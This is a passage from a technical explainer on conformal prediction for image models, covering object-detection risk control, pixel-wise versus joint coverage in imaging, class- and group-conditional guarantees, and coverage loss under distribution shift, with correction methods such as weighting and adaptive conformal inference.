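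In *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control*, Andéol, Mossina and colleagues (2025) also calibrate the confidence threshold, because it determines how many boxes the detector keeps. They first choose this threshold to limit a loss for having too few boxes. Then they choose a margin for the boxes and a threshold for each box's set of classes. Each of these two choices has its own loss and α.

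The loss for too few boxes can be strict or lenient. If an image has four objects and the detector keeps three boxes, the strict loss is 1 and the lenient loss is 0.25. Both only compare the number of boxes with the number of objects, so four boxes in the wrong places would give a loss of zero. The location loss partly corrects this by matching every true object with the nearest remaining box, even if that box belongs to something else. A missed object then counts as a failure unless the margin expands that box enough to contain it. The guarantee therefore covers missed objects, but a detector that misses many of them will need very large boxes.

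Both steps use the same calibration images, which complicates the proof because the confidence threshold already depends on them. Andéol and colleagues therefore compute two versions of the threshold. The cautious version is applied to new images and assumes the worst loss for the new image, as in ordinary conformal risk control. Theıother version is used to calibrate the margins and class sets. It assumes a loss of zero and so keeps the same number of boxes or fewer. The average location loss on new images is then at most its α, provided this α exceeds the confidence step's α by at least 1/(n + 1). The class loss is limited in the same way. With limits of 5% each, the larger of the two losses is at most 10% on average. The engineers must fix these limits before looking at the calibration data.

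The theorem also requires the location and class losses to reach zero at the most permissive settings, so the detector must produce at least one box for every image, because a margin can only enlarge an existing box. The losses are also not always monotone, because keeping one more box can change which box is nearest to an object. Andéol and colleagues replace them with monotone upper bounds, which makes the boxes and class sets somewhat larger.

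Extra boxes can only help the detector meet these limits, so the limits don't restrict false detections. Andéol and colleagues point out that a loss that penalizes both too many and too few boxes would not be monotone. Learn then Test can handle such a loss. In its main example, on everyday photographs from COCO, Angelopoulos and colleagues calibrated three thresholds together to guarantee recall, average IoU and class coverage. False detections reduced the last two. They calculated a p-value for each risk and used the largest. The limits were loose, with at least 50% recall, 50% IoU and 75% coverage, at δ = 0.1.

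### Why pixel-by-pixel coverage falls short

Restoring an image means estimating it from incomplete or noisy measurements. Taking fewer measurements makes an MRI scan faster, for example, but many different images may then fit the data. Neural networks can still produce a sharp picture, but Wen, Ahmad and Schniter (2025) warn in *Minimax Multi-Target Conformal Prediction with Applications to Imaging Inverse Problems* that plausible details in it may be false.

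Giving each pixel an interval that contains its true brightness with 90% probability does not provide the same guarantee for the whole image. An image of 256 by 256 pixels has 65,536 of these intervals, and on average about 6,550 of them will miss. The misses may be clustered, and 6,550 pixels are enough to fill a square of about 81 by 81, which could hide an entire lesion. If the misses were instead independent, the chance of every interval being right would be about 10^(−2999).

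A Bonferroni correction would fix this in principle by giving each pixel an error rate of 0.1/65,536. With n calibration images, a pixel's conformal threshold is finite only if n + 1 is at least 1 divided by the pixel's error rate, so the correction would need at least 655,359 calibration images. The many pixels in each image don't reduce this number, because each image provides only one error per pixel position.

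The pixel intervals can be combined into **one score for the whole image**. For each calibration image, the score is the largest pixel error after dividing each error by the model's own uncertainty estimate for that pixel. The usual conformal threshold on these scores gives intervals that contain all 65,536 true values at once with 90% probability. Nine calibration images are enough for a finite threshold. However, the worst pixel in each image sets the width of every interval, so the intervals may be too wide to be useful if the uncertainty estimates are poor. If a few wrong pixels are acceptable, conformal risk control can limit their average share instead.

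Another option is to calculate **intervals in a learned representation**, which describes the image with far fewer numbers. Wen and colleagues cite earlier work that computed intervals along the principal components of the restoration's uncertainty, the directions in which plausible images differ most. Other researchers used a generative network whose internal variables correspond to meaningful attributes. Ten such variables would need only 99 calibration images under a Bonferroni correction. But the guarantee covers only what the variables can represent, which may not include an unusual lesion.

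### Intervals for what the image is used for

Users often need a number from an image, such as the amount of fat or the probability of a torn meniscus. A guarantee can apply directly to the number that the measuring software would give on the true image. For each scan, a generative network produces a set of plausible images, the software measures each one, and the spread of the results gives an initial interval. Calibration on scans with known true images then widens or narrows this interval. As with any conformal method, a bad generative network makes the intervals wider, but the coverage guarantee still holds. The guarantee covers only the software's output, so if the software would misdiagnose the true image, the interval may contain that misdiagnosis.

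Wen and colleagues extend this to several numbers at once. Their minimax method works as follows:

1. On a separate set of tuning images, compute the nonconformity scores for each number.
2. On the calibration images, replace each score with the share of tuning scores for the same number that are no larger. All scores now run from 0 to 1.
3. Keep the largest of these shares for each image, and find the conformal threshold as usual.

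Without the second step, a number measured on a larger scale would dominate the maximum, and the others would get unnecessarily wide intervals. The joint guarantee holds for any amount of tuning data. With enough tuning and calibration data, the method also minimizes the highest coverage of any single number, as far as joint coverage allows.

They tested this on knee scans from the fastMRI dataset with an eighth of the usual measurements, using 656 images for tuning, 1,073 for calibration and 459 for testing. For the probabilities of five knee conditions, all five intervals were correct at once in 90.0% of cases, against a target of 90%. An older method, which assumes that the errors are independent, reached 93.4% with generally wider intervals. Another earlier method also hit the target almost exactly, but when bounding four measures of image quality, it covered one of them nearly 100% of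 the time with a needlessly wide interval. The images are slices, many from each knee, and the experiment divided them at random, so its results are better evidence about new slices from the same knees than about new patients.

Joint coverage also solves a problem with scans that stop early. Suppose a scanner collects data in five rounds and stops as soon as the interval is narrow enough. Even if the intervals have 90% coverage in each round, the final interval may have less, because it was selected for being narrow. In the experiments by Wen and colleagues, coverage at the stopping point was below the target when they calibrated each round separately. Calibrating all five rounds jointly fixed this but made the scans somewhat longer.

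In image regression, a model predicts a number directly from the input image, without restoring the image first. Conformal prediction then needs only one error per image, but the basic version gives every image an interval of the same width. In *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Image Regression Models*, Lei-Cramer, Jones and Wendelberger (2026) adjust the width using similar training images. Their model uses 48-by-48-pixel X-ray images of simulated fusion experiments to estimate how unevenly the energy reached the fuel capsule.

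Because pixel distances are a poor guide to similarity, the method first reduces each image to six principal components, which capture 90% of the variance. A Gaussian process, a statistical model of smooth functions, then estimates how strongly each component affects the answer, and components with stronger effects get more weight in the distance between two images. For a new image, the method finds the 30 nearest training images and measures the spread of their true answers. It divides each calibration error by the spread around that calibration image before finding the threshold, then multiplies the threshold by the new image's spread to get the interval.

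With 1,315 calibration and 1,315 test images, basic conformal prediction gave a constant interval size of 0.152 for one type of unevenness. The nearest-neighbour method's intervals varied with the image, with the middle half ranging from 0.126 to 0.179, but their median size was also 0.152. Their coverage was 88.4%, and the shortfall from the 90% target is within the range expected by chance. Scaling the intervals by the variation among 30 runs of the model did slightly better, with a median size of 0.144 and 90.5% coverage.

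The nearest-neighbour method of Lei-Cramer and colleagues is most useful for models that always give the same answer to the same image, since repeated runs of such a model show no variation. But the spread among neighbours is only a rough substitute for the model's error. Where the answers vary a lot, the method gives wide intervals even if the model is very accurate there.

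## Why average guarantees can fail for a class, a group or a single image

The guarantees for labels, boxes and masks all limit the average error over images. That average can meet its target while coverage for one group is zero, as with the factory's brass parts. This can happen even when the calibration images and the new ones come from the same distribution.

Suppose 95% of a skin clinic's patients have light skin and 5% have dark skin. If the prediction sets contain the true diagnosis for 92% of the light-skinned patients but only 52% of the dark-skinned ones, overall coverage is 0.95 × 92% + 0.05 × 52%, which is 90%. A group that makes up a share s of the images can have a miss rate as high as α/s. At α = 0.1, a group that makes up 20% of the images could have coverage as low as 50%.

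Mehrtens and colleagues found such a gap in a skin-lesion experiment on the HAM10K dataset. They calibrated APS on 500 images at a time and averaged the results over five networks and ten calibration samples. Overall coverage met the target, but it was above the target only for nevi (ordinary moles) and below it for the other six classes, including melanoma. This is probably because nevi are so common that they largely determine the single threshold, while the classifier gives rarer conditions lower probabilities, so their scores exceed the threshold more often. A clinic would want higher coverage for melanoma than for nevi, since missing a melanoma is far more dangerous than missing a mole.

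### No useful guarantee for every single image

Ideally, coverage would be at least 90% for each individual photograph. Vovk proved that a method can guarantee this for all distributions only by returning nearly useless sets. For almost any image with zero probability of turning up again, every possible label must have at least a 90% chance of being in the set. The average set for such an image would contain at least 4.5 of the factory's five bins, or 900 of ImageNet's thousand labels. A method can reach this minimum while ignoring the photograph, by returning all five bins 90% of the time and an empty set otherwise. Lei and Wasserman (2012), in *Distribution Free Prediction Bands*, proved a similar result for numerical answers, where the intervals become infinitely long.

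Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing*, give a short proof. For the factory it goes like this:

1. Take a photograph x that has zero probability of appearing in the calibration set. Imagine a second factory that is identical except that the true bin for x is chosen at random from the five.
2. Calibration sets from the two factories look the same, because neither will contain x. The method therefore returns the same sets for x, with the same probabilities, in both.
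3. In the second factory, the set must still contain the true bin with probability at least 90%. Since that bin is random, the probability equals the average set size divided by five.
4. The average set size for x is therefore at least 4.5 in the second factory, and so in the real one too.

The paper treats leaving a label out of the set as rejecting that label in a hypothesis test. No test can use a sample to distinguish the two factories, so this one rejects a randomly chosen label with probability at most α.

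Digital photographs have a finite number of possible pixel values, so one can repeat exactly, but this hardly changes the argument. If a photograph has probability p, n calibration images include it with probability at most np, and the minimum average set size becomes 5 × (1 − α − np). With 1,000 calibration images and a one-in-a-billion photograph, the minimum is 4.499995 bins.

Stronger guarantees are possible with further assumptions. Lei and Wasserman's own method approaches the target for every input as the sample grows, if the distribution is smooth enough. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) mentions another approach, by Zhang and Candès, which assumes that the scores follow a mixture distribution.

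Smoothness lets a method learn about one image from its neighbours, but a photograph has almost no useful neighbours in pixel space. Suppose the factory photographs the same sound part twice, and sensor noise changes each pixel value by a typical two levels out of 255. The two photographs are then about 4.3 apart, more than twice the 1.9 that a hairline crack adds. A neighbourhood large enough to include the second photograph would therefore also include an image of the part with a crack.

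It is also unclear what 90% coverage for one photograph would mean to an inspector. A part is either cracked or not, so once the factory has set its threshold, the set for a given photograph either contains the true bin or doesn't. The 90% could only refer to other calibration sets the factory might have drawn. It is more useful to ask how often the sets contain the true bin for a group of similar parts.

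The average guarantee still limits how many images can have low coverage. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (Colombo, 2026) uses Markov's inequality to show that at least a share 1 − s of images have coverage of at least 1 − α/s. At α = 0.1, at least half of the images have 80% coverage or more, and at least four fifths have 50% or more. The bound gives no guarantee for the tenth of images with the lowest coverage.

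Colombo also gives a bound based on V, the variance of coverage from image to image:

coverage ≥ 1 − α − √( V(1 − s)/s ), for at least a share 1 − s of images

If coverage across images had a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, at least 90% of images would have coverage of 75% or more. But the variance, V, is unknown, and using its largest possible value, α(1 − α), gives a bound no better than Markov's. An estimate of V would need a limit on its error, and Colombo concedes that no finite sample can guarantee such a limit without further assumptions.

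### Protecting every large group

A hospital might accept 90% coverage in every group that makes up at least 5% of its patients, without specifying the groups in advance. It could achieve this by aiming for 99.5% coverage overall. Even if all the misses fell within one such group, its miss rate would be at most 0.5%/5%, or 10%. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) prove in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* that no method can do essentially better for numerical answers. On ImageNet, this approach would produce large prediction sets, since RAPS sets already averaged 37.8 labels at 99% coverage.

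Limiting the groups to similar images doesn't help if similarity means pixel distance. Barber and colleagues consider all groups that each contain every image within some distance of a chosen point. If images have at least 2n + 1 dimensions, where n is the number of labelled images, the same negative result applies to any method whose guarantee needs only exchangeability. This is because one can almost always find a centre and a distance that include any chosen subset of the labelled images and exclude the rest, so these groups are as flexible as arbitrary ones. Photographs with 150,528 values meet the condition for up to 75,263 labelled images.

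Useful sets become possible when the number of dimensions is small compared with s × n/(ln n)², where s is the smallest group's share. For 100,000 images and groups of 5%, that expression is about 38. The last layer of a ResNet-18 has 512 features, so replacing pixels with learned features still doesn't meet this theorem's condition.

### A threshold for each class

A team can get a guarantee for each group by choosing the groups in advance. For classes, the standard method is label-conditional conformal prediction, a form of Mondrian conformal prediction. The factory calculates the threshold for "cracked" using only cracked calibration parts, and does the same for every other bin. For a new part, it compares each bin's score with that bin's threshold. If the part is cracked, it is exchangeable with the cracked calibration parts, so the usual rank argument proves 90% coverage for cracked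 parts.

Vovk tested the method on sorting email, with a target miss rate of 5%. With one threshold for both classes, the sets missed the true label for 3.6% of legitimate emails and 9.1% of spam, averaged over eight runs. Separate thresholds for each class brought these rates to 5.1% and 5.2%. The share of messages that got both labels rose from 0.4% to 1.2%.

The minimum of 9 calibration images at α = 0.1 now applies to each class, and any class with fewer appears in every prediction set. ImageNet's 1,000 classes would therefore need at least 9,000 calibration images, and coverage would still vary widely between classes because each threshold would depend on so few images. Vovk suggests keeping the typical group above about 100 images, which would bring the total for ImageNet to about 100,000.

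Rare classes make random sampling inefficient. If 1% of parts are cracked, the factory needs about 1,440 random parts for a 95% chance of getting at least nine cracked ones. But the guarantee only requires exchangeability within each class, so the factory can collect extra cracked parts, as long as it chooses them at random from all cracked parts. It can also set a stricter target for the most serious defect, though a 1% miss rate for cracks would require at least 99 cracked calibration parts.

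Mehrtens and colleagues object that a hospital may need separate calibration images for every combination of class and patient attribute, and that it might do better to use those images for training. For example, seven skin conditions, two sexes and three skin tones make 42 combinations, which would take 4,200 images at 100 per combination. More training could make the prediction sets smaller, but it wouldn't guarantee how often they include melanoma when it is present. Reserving 100 melanoma images for calibration seems justified if missing a melanoma is the main concern.

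When there are many classes, a team can cluster those with similar score distributions and calibrate one threshold per cluster, as Ding and colleagues proposed in 2023. The team uses some of the labelled images to form the clusters and the rest to calibrate the thresholds. For example, if there are a thousand classes with 10 images each, and the team uses half the images to form 20 clusters, an average of 250 images remain for each threshold.

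The theorem guarantees coverage for each cluster, but the guarantee for a single class weakens as the scores of the classes in the cluster differ more. If the share of scores below any given threshold differs by at most 3 percentage points between any two of these classes, each class has at least 87% coverage when the cluster has 90%. Five images are little evidence of whether a rare class belongs in its cluster, so pooling is least reliable for rare classes, even though they need it most.

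### Groups that overlap

Patients belong to several groups at once, such as women and people over 60. Barber and colleagues compute a threshold for each group and apply the largest one that fits the patient, which is valid but can make the sets unnecessarily large. Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, give each group an adjustable number and use the sum of a patient's numbers as the threshold:

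1. For a new image, choose a candidate label and add its score to the n calibration scores.
2. Find the group numbers that minimize the total pinball loss over all n + 1 images. This loss charges 1 − α for each unit by which a score is above its threshold, and α for each unit by which it is below.
3. Keep the candidate label if its score is at or below the new image's threshold.

When the loss is at its minimum, raising a group's number can't reduce it, so at most a share α of that group's images have scores above their thresholds. When the candidate label is the true one, the new image is exchangeable with the others, so every group has coverage of at least 1 − α.

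If the scores vary continuously, coverage for a group that makes up a share s of the images exceeds the target by at most K/((n + 1)s), where K is the number of groups and n is the number of calibration images. With a 90% target, five groups and 1,000 calibration images, coverage for a group that makes up 5% of the images is between 90% and 100%. With 10,000 calibration images, the upper limit falls to 91%. A randomized version of the method gives exactly 90%. Leaving the new image out of the fit would be simpler, but in simulations by Gibbs and colleagues, coverage then fell noticeably below the target once the number of adjustable terms reached 5% to 10% of the number of calibration images.

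The guarantee covers only the groups on the list. Listing "women" and "over 60" separately does not guarantee 90% coverage for women over 60. Adding every combination eventually makes the method useless, because with n + 1 or more independent terms it can fit every score exactly, and the sets include every answer. Gibbs and colleagues handle richer families by adding a penalty on complicated thresholds. Coverage is then no longer exact, but the method estimates how far it will be from the target. In their test on crime rates in different communities, these estimates were accurate. An older method that gives more weight to similar examples missed the target by about as much but gave no estimate of the gap.

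### Local thresholds from learned features

When nobody can name the right groups, a network's features can define them. Lei and Wasserman divide the input space into cells and calibrate separately in each one. This avoids the impossibility theorem because new images fall into the same cells, even though no exact image repeats. The guarantee holds in each cell for any division fixed before calibration, even one that assigns each image by coin toss. The features determine whether the images in a cell are similarly difficult.

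Gibbs and colleagues applied their method to RxRx1, a collection of microscope images of cells given one of 1,339 genetic treatments in 51 experiments. Image quality varies between experiments, but the user may not know which experiment a new image comes from. They therefore trained a model to estimate the probability that an image came from each experiment, based on a network's features, and used these probabilities in place of group membership. The theorem guarantees 90% coverage for a given experiment when each image is weighted by its estimated probability of coming from that experiment. Coverage for the real experiment is close to 90% only if the estimates are good.

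*Quantifying and Improving Adaptivity in Conformal Prediction Through Input Transformations* (Jang and Lee, 2026) groups images by difficulty. Jang and Lee add random noise to each image several times and measure how much the classifier's output changes, counting images with stable outputs as easy. They then set a separate threshold for each difficulty group. Coverage within each group is guaranteed if they use different calibration images to form the groups and to set the thresholds.

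They tested nine classifiers on ImageNet. In each run they sorted 20,000 test images by difficulty into 50 equal bins and recorded the largest gap between a bin's coverage and the 90% target:

| Method | Largest gap, average of nine classifiers | Largest gap, ViT-H-14 |
|---|---|---|
| LAC | 30.4 points | 43.0 points |
| RAPS | 15.5 points | 16.0 points |
| APS | 6.5 points | 4.3 points |
| LAC with a threshold per difficulty group | 5.0 points | 4.3 points |

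ViT-H-14 was the most accurate of the nine classifiers, at 88.5%, yet LAC covered only 47% of the images in its worst bin. Separate thresholds removed nearly all this unevenness. With 400 images per bin, chance alone would produce a largest gap of nearly 4 points. But the comparison favours the new method, because Jang and Lee used the same kind of difficulty estimate to form the groups and to judge the results. APS did almost as well, but it produced the largest sets on average.

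Local methods don't always help. On CIFAR-10, Colombo tried a method that gives more weight to calibration images with features similar to the test image's. It used 80 features from VGG, an older network. Coverage fell to 93.0%, below the 95% target, and was no more even than with ordinary conformal prediction.

### Measuring adaptivity

An adaptive method gives larger prediction sets to harder images, which keeps coverage about the same for easy and hard images. The most common test, size-stratified coverage violation, groups test images by the size of their prediction sets and measures the largest gap between a group's coverage and the target. If every image had 90% coverage, every group would too, so a gap that isn't due to chance shows that some images don't have 90% coverage.

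The lack of a gap proves much less, because a method can show no gap without adapting to the image at all. A method that returns the top five labels for every image has only one set size, so it gets a perfect score if its overall coverage happens to be 90%. Jang and Lee point out that coverage in a group containing most of the images will always be close to the target, while coverage in a small group is very noisy. With 20 images and a true coverage of 90%, the standard deviation of the measured coverage is 6.7 points.

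Grouping images by how highly the classifier ranks the true label is no better. A classifier with 80% accuracy ranks the true label first for 80% of images, so most images end up in one group. The ranking also largely determines whether the set contains the true label. If no set has more than ten labels, coverage is zero for images whose true label ranks thirtieth, even if the method is working as intended. Another measure, deficit, counts how many labels a set would need to add to reach the true one, but returning every label gives a perfect deficit of zero.

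Colombo proposes measuring how much coverage varies across images, using the variance of coverage estimated from whether the prediction sets contained the true label for each image's nearest neighbours. For CIFAR-10 the estimates were 0.007 or 0.008 for all four methods tested. But at this sample size, the formula for the number of neighbours gives only eight. Even if every image had 95% coverage, the average of eight outcomes would have a variance of 0.95 × 0.05/8, or about 0.006. Most of the reported variance is therefore probably noise, and the differences between the methods mean little.

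Jang and Lee use equal bins, which avoids the problem of very small groups. Besides the largest coverage gap, they measure how closely average set size follows the average rank of the true label across bins. In 24 of 36 combinations of classifier and method, this second measure was the best of five at predicting whether harder groups of images got larger sets. Its score falls as classifiers improve, from 0.93 for ResNet-18 to 0.63 for ViT-H-14 with their own method, because a good classifier ranks the true label first in almost every bin. Researchers can therefore use it to compare methods on the same classifier, but not to compare different classifiers.

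Stability under noise is also an imperfect measure of difficulty. If a classifier labels a melanoma as a nevus in every noisy copy, the image counts as easy. It is then grouped with images that are mostly classified correctly, and the group can reach 90% coverage even if this image's prediction set leaves out "melanoma". A clinic concerned about missed melanomas therefore has to measure coverage on melanomas separately.

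## When the images in use differ from the calibration images

Even a separate threshold for melanomas works only on photographs like those in the calibration set. If the clinic buys a new camera or starts treating patients from another region, its guarantees no longer cover the new photographs.

The rank argument in the proof of conformal coverage fails when the new photograph isn't exchangeable with the calibration photographs, because its true-label score may no longer be equally likely to take any position among the calibration scores. Suppose the factory replaces its lamp, and a quarter of the true-label scores now exceed the threshold of 0.81. Coverage is then 75% instead of 90%, and the calibration set contains no evidence of the drop. More photographs taken under the old lamp would only make the estimate of the old threshold more precise. Conformal risk control fails at the same step,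 since its proof also treats the new image as equally likely to be any of the n + 1 images. The binomial calculation behind a test set bound is still correct, but it bounds only the error rate under the old lamp.

### Three kinds of shift

In covariate shift, the mix of images changes, but a given image is as likely as before to have each label. For example, the share of brass parts at the factory rises from 10% to 50%, but a photograph of a brass part with a dark line is as likely as before to show a crack.

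In label shift, some classes become more or less common, but the images within each class look the same as before. For example, a bad batch of metal might make cracked parts more common without changing what they look like.

In joint shift, the images and their relation to the labels can both change. A new steel supplier might deliver parts with harmless rolling marks, so a dark line that used to mean a crack now usually doesn't. Moving to a new hospital often causes joint shift too, because the scanners, patients and disease rates differ. Small, deliberate changes to an image and shifts caused by a machine's own actions need other methods.

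### How much coverage is lost

Even a careful attempt to collect more images of the same kind can produce a shift. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) repeated the process used to build ImageNet's validation set and collected 10,000 new images, called ImageNet-V2. They took photographs from the same website and a similar period, and had crowd workers check them under the original instructions. Accuracy still fell by roughly 11 to 14 percentage points, with ResNet-152 dropping from 78.3% to 67.0%. A Clopper-Pearson limit based on the 50,000 old images would have put ResNet-152's error rate at no more than 22.0%, but the model got 33.0% of the new images wrong.

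Chance can't explain this, because with 10,000 images even a 99.99% confidence interval extends at most two points either way. Years of tuning on the old images probably didn't cause it either, since the newest models should have been affected most but lost slightly less accuracy than older ones. When Recht and colleagues kept only the easiest of their candidate images, accuracies returned almost exactly to their old levels. A slight difference in how people select images can apparently invalidate a bound.

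Conformal prediction has the same problem. In *Empirically Validating Conformal Prediction on Modern Vision Architectures Under Distribution Shift*, Kasa and Taylor (2023) calibrated six classifiers on half of ImageNet's validation images, then used the same thresholds on other image collections. With LAC and a 90% target, coverage on ImageNet-V2 was about 81% for all six. The table shows the results for ViT-B, the most accurate classifier.

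| Test images | LAC coverage | RAPS coverage | APS coverage | Average APS set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 90.0% | 89.9% | 90.0% | 4.6 labels |
| ImageNet-V2 | 80.5% | 84.3% | 87.7% | 9.1 labels |
| ImageNet-R (drawings, cartoons and other renditions) | 58.1% | 67.9% | 83.6% | 27.5 labels |
| ImageNet-A (photographs that a ResNet-50 gets wrong) | 48.6% | 63.6% | 80.3% | 16.4 labels |

APS lost the least coverage because its sets grew the most. Kasa and Taylor treat larger sets as a sign of greater uncertainty, but users can't rely on this sign. When they reduced the contrast of the ImageNet photographs, ViT-B's average LAC set shrank from 1.19 labels to 1.04 while coverage fell to 68%. LAC includes a label only if its probability is high enough, and an uncertain classifier spreads probability over so many labels that few qualify.

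Medical images show similar losses. Mehrtens and colleagues trained and calibrated a tumour classifier on images from three of the five hospitals in CAMELYON17, a collection of tissue images. Coverage met the target on new images from those three hospitals but not on images from the other two. Coverage also missed the target when they kept the original hospitals and changed only the proportions of the two classes. *Estimating Test Performance for AI Medical Devices under Distribution Shift* (Lu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2022) reports that a classifier's accuracy on the same collection fell from 99% to 85% at a new hospital. Six methods for estimating the new accuracy without labels were off by an average of 9 to 21 points. Temperature scaling reduced the errors to between 4 and 8 points, which is still too much for a guarantee. *Three Applications of Conformal Prediction for Rating Breast Density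 in Mammography* (Lu, Chang and colleagues, 2022) reports lower coverage and larger prediction sets at an outside hospital after calibration on mammograms from a trial with 33 sites.

### Classes that disappear behind the average

The average can hide much worse failures. In *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?*, Sharma and Dutta (2026) audited CLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP, three families of models that match images to text. They calibrated APS on 25,000 ImageNet photographs with a 90% target, then applied the threshold to ImageNet-Sketch, which has about 50 drawings for each of the same thousand classes.

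Average coverage was close to 86% for all three models. Coverage was zero in the worst class, and the lowest 5% of classes had at most about 52% to 57% coverage.

With a thousand classes and 50 images each, some classes will look bad by luck. Sharma and Dutta therefore computed a floor for what chance allows:

1. Assume that every class has exactly 90% coverage.
2. For each class, draw a random number of covered images from a binomial distribution with the real number of test images, and divide to get a coverage rate.
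3. Record the lowest rate among all the classes.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the 2.5th percentile of the lowest rates.

A class with 50 images and a true coverage of 90% falls below the 70% floor only about once in 57,000 cases, so a thousand classes should almost never include one. In the audit, 10% to 12% of the classes were below the floor. The lower average coverage doesn't explain this either, because if every class had 86% coverage, only about one in a thousand would be below 70%.

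Shift isn't the only cause of low coverage in some classes, since the worst class had only about 20% coverage even on ordinary ImageNet photographs. On sketches, coverage tended to be lower in the classes that the models recognized less accurately, with a rank correlation of about 0.7. But accuracy, confidence and coverage on photographs all had correlations below 0.2 with coverage on sketches, so a user couldn't have used them to identify the failing classes in advance.

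The table shows how several repairs worked for CLIP.

| Method | Labelled sketches needed | Average coverage | Worst class | Average set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold from photographs | No | 86.2% | 0% | 26.7 labels |
| A threshold per class from photographs | No | 87.3% | 0% | 45.3 labels |
| A threshold per cluster of classes | No | 83.0% | 0% | 29.6 labels |
| Conf-OT | No | 89.8% | 0% | 27.9 labels |
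| One threshold, with a 99.9% target | No | 99.8% | 31% | 453.4 labels |
| A threshold per class from sketches | Yes | 91.1% | 75% | 39.2 labels |

Conf-OT adjusts the scores of a batch of unlabelled sketches to match the class proportions in the calibration set. It nearly restored average coverage but did not improve coverage for the worst class. Another method treated the model's top answers as labels and used them to set class thresholds. Those answers are wrong most often in the classes that need a new threshold, and the method reduced average coverage to between 61% and 71%.

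Larger models didn't solve the problem. The biggest CLIP model was 61% accurate on sketches, compared with 48% for the smallest, but 11% of its classes were still below the floor. Sending images with more than five labels to a person raised CLIP's coverage to 88% on the remaining images, which were only 47% of the sketches. The 88% is a measured result with no guarantee, because selecting images this way changes the population.

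### Weighting the calibration images

Weighted conformal prediction corrects for covariate shift by giving more influence to calibration images that resemble the new ones. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, start from the density ratio

w(x) = density of x among new images / density of x among calibration images

For a new image x, calibration image i gets the weight

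pᵢ = w(xᵢ) / ( w(x₁) + … + w(xₙ) + w(x) )

The new image gets the remaining weight, w(x) divided by the same total, and counts as having an infinite score. The threshold is the smallest score such that images with that score or lower have a total weight of at least 1 − α. If all the weights are equal, the method is ordinary conformal prediction.

The weighting works because it reflects how likely each image is to be the new one. If someone shuffles the n + 1 images and hides which one is new, each is equally likely to be the new one under exchangeability. Under covariate shift, the probability is proportional to w(xᵢ), so the weighted scores describe where the new score is likely to fall. Multiplying every w by the same number leaves these probabilities unchanged, so the ratio needs to be known only up to a constant.

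Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on measurements of aircraft wing noise with five input variables. A shift that they created themselves reduced average coverage from 90.2% to 82.2%, and the true weights brought it back to 90.8%. Coverage also varied more between trials because unequal weights make the sample effectively smaller. The usual approximation is

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

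Suppose the factory tried out its new lamp for 10 of its 1,000 calibration photographs and now uses it for 91% of parts. Each photograph taken under the new lamp then has a weight of about 100, and each of the others has a weight of about 0.1. The sum of the weights is 1,099 and the sum of their squares is about 100,010, so the effective sample size is 1,099²/100,010, or about 12 images.

For a new photograph under the new lamp, the total weight is 1,199, so the photographs above the threshold can have a combined weight of at most 10% of that, or 119.9. The new photograph takes up 100, and the remaining 19.9 is too little for any of the ten heavy calibration photographs. The threshold must therefore be at least as high as the highest of their scores. With only eight heavy photographs, the new one's share would just exceed 10%, and its prediction set would contain every bin. It would be better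 to photograph and label a few dozen more parts under the new lamp.

In this example the factory knows which lamp it used, but usually someone has to estimate the density ratio, which is very hard with 150,528 pixel values per image. A common approach is to train a second classifier to distinguish calibration images from an equal number of new ones. If it gives an image a probability p of being new, the estimated weight is p/(1 − p). Probabilities of 0.99 and 0.999 give weights of 99 and 999, so an error of less than one percentage point can change the weight tenfold. A network can often tell two cameras apart from their noise alone. It then gives nearly all the calibration images weights close to zero, and the prediction sets include every label.

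The ratio is easier to estimate from a few learned features than from pixels, but the labels must then have the same probabilities given those features in the calibration images and the new ones. The theorem also requires that every kind of new image could have appeared in the calibration set, so weighting ordinary photographs cannot make them represent pencil sketches.

Recent theory has improved the method for cases where the images do overlap. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) adds the stronger guarantee that specifies δ, by aiming for a higher coverage level. It also warns against bounds that depend on the largest weight. In its example, one group has a weight of about 21 and everything else about 0.99, so such a bound treats the calibration set as 21 times smaller than it is. But the weights must average 1, so the group can make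 up only about one image in 2,000, and the effective sample size is still over 80% of the original. *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) shows that weights estimated partly from the calibration images can make coverage less variable than the true weights do. This result is for large samples, so it gives little assurance to a factory with 12 effective images.

### Correcting for new class frequencies

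Label shift is much easier to correct because it requires only one ratio per class, however many pixels the images have. Angelopoulos and colleagues use the same weighted method, where each class's weight is its new frequency divided by its old one.

Suppose a single threshold covers 60% of cracked parts and 91% of all others. If 3% of parts are cracked, overall coverage is 90%. If a bad batch raises that share to 20%, coverage falls to 85%. A hospital might know its new class frequencies from patient records. The factory could estimate its class frequencies from its classifier's answers. If the classifier flags 90% of cracked parts and 5% of the others, and now flags 22% of all parts, the share that is cracked must be (22 − 5)/(90 − 5), or 20%. That estimate has sampling error, which a strict guarantee has to account for.

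If each class has its own threshold, the class frequencies aren't needed, because under pure label shift a cracked part is still exchangeable with the cracked calibration parts. In a controlled test in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) confirmed that coverage then stays close to the target in every class. Neither correction is valid if cracked parts start to look different.

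### Adjusting the threshold as labels arrive

A system that soon learns the right answers can correct itself without assuming anything about the shift. In adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès proposed in 2021, the system changes its working error level after each image:

new level = old level + γ × (α − miss)

Here miss is 1 if the last set left out the true label and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, a miss lowers the level by 0.009, which tends to make the next set larger, and a hit raises it by 0.001.

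The level can't drift far. If it falls to zero or below, the system returns every label, so it can't miss and the level rises. The system returns an empty set when the level is one or above, so it misses and the level falls. Because the level's total change is limited, the miss rate must end up close to α. Starting from a level of 0.1, the miss rate over T images differs from α by at most (0.9 + γ)/(γT). After 10,000 images, the miss rate is between 9.1% and 10.9%, regardless of any changes to the lamp.

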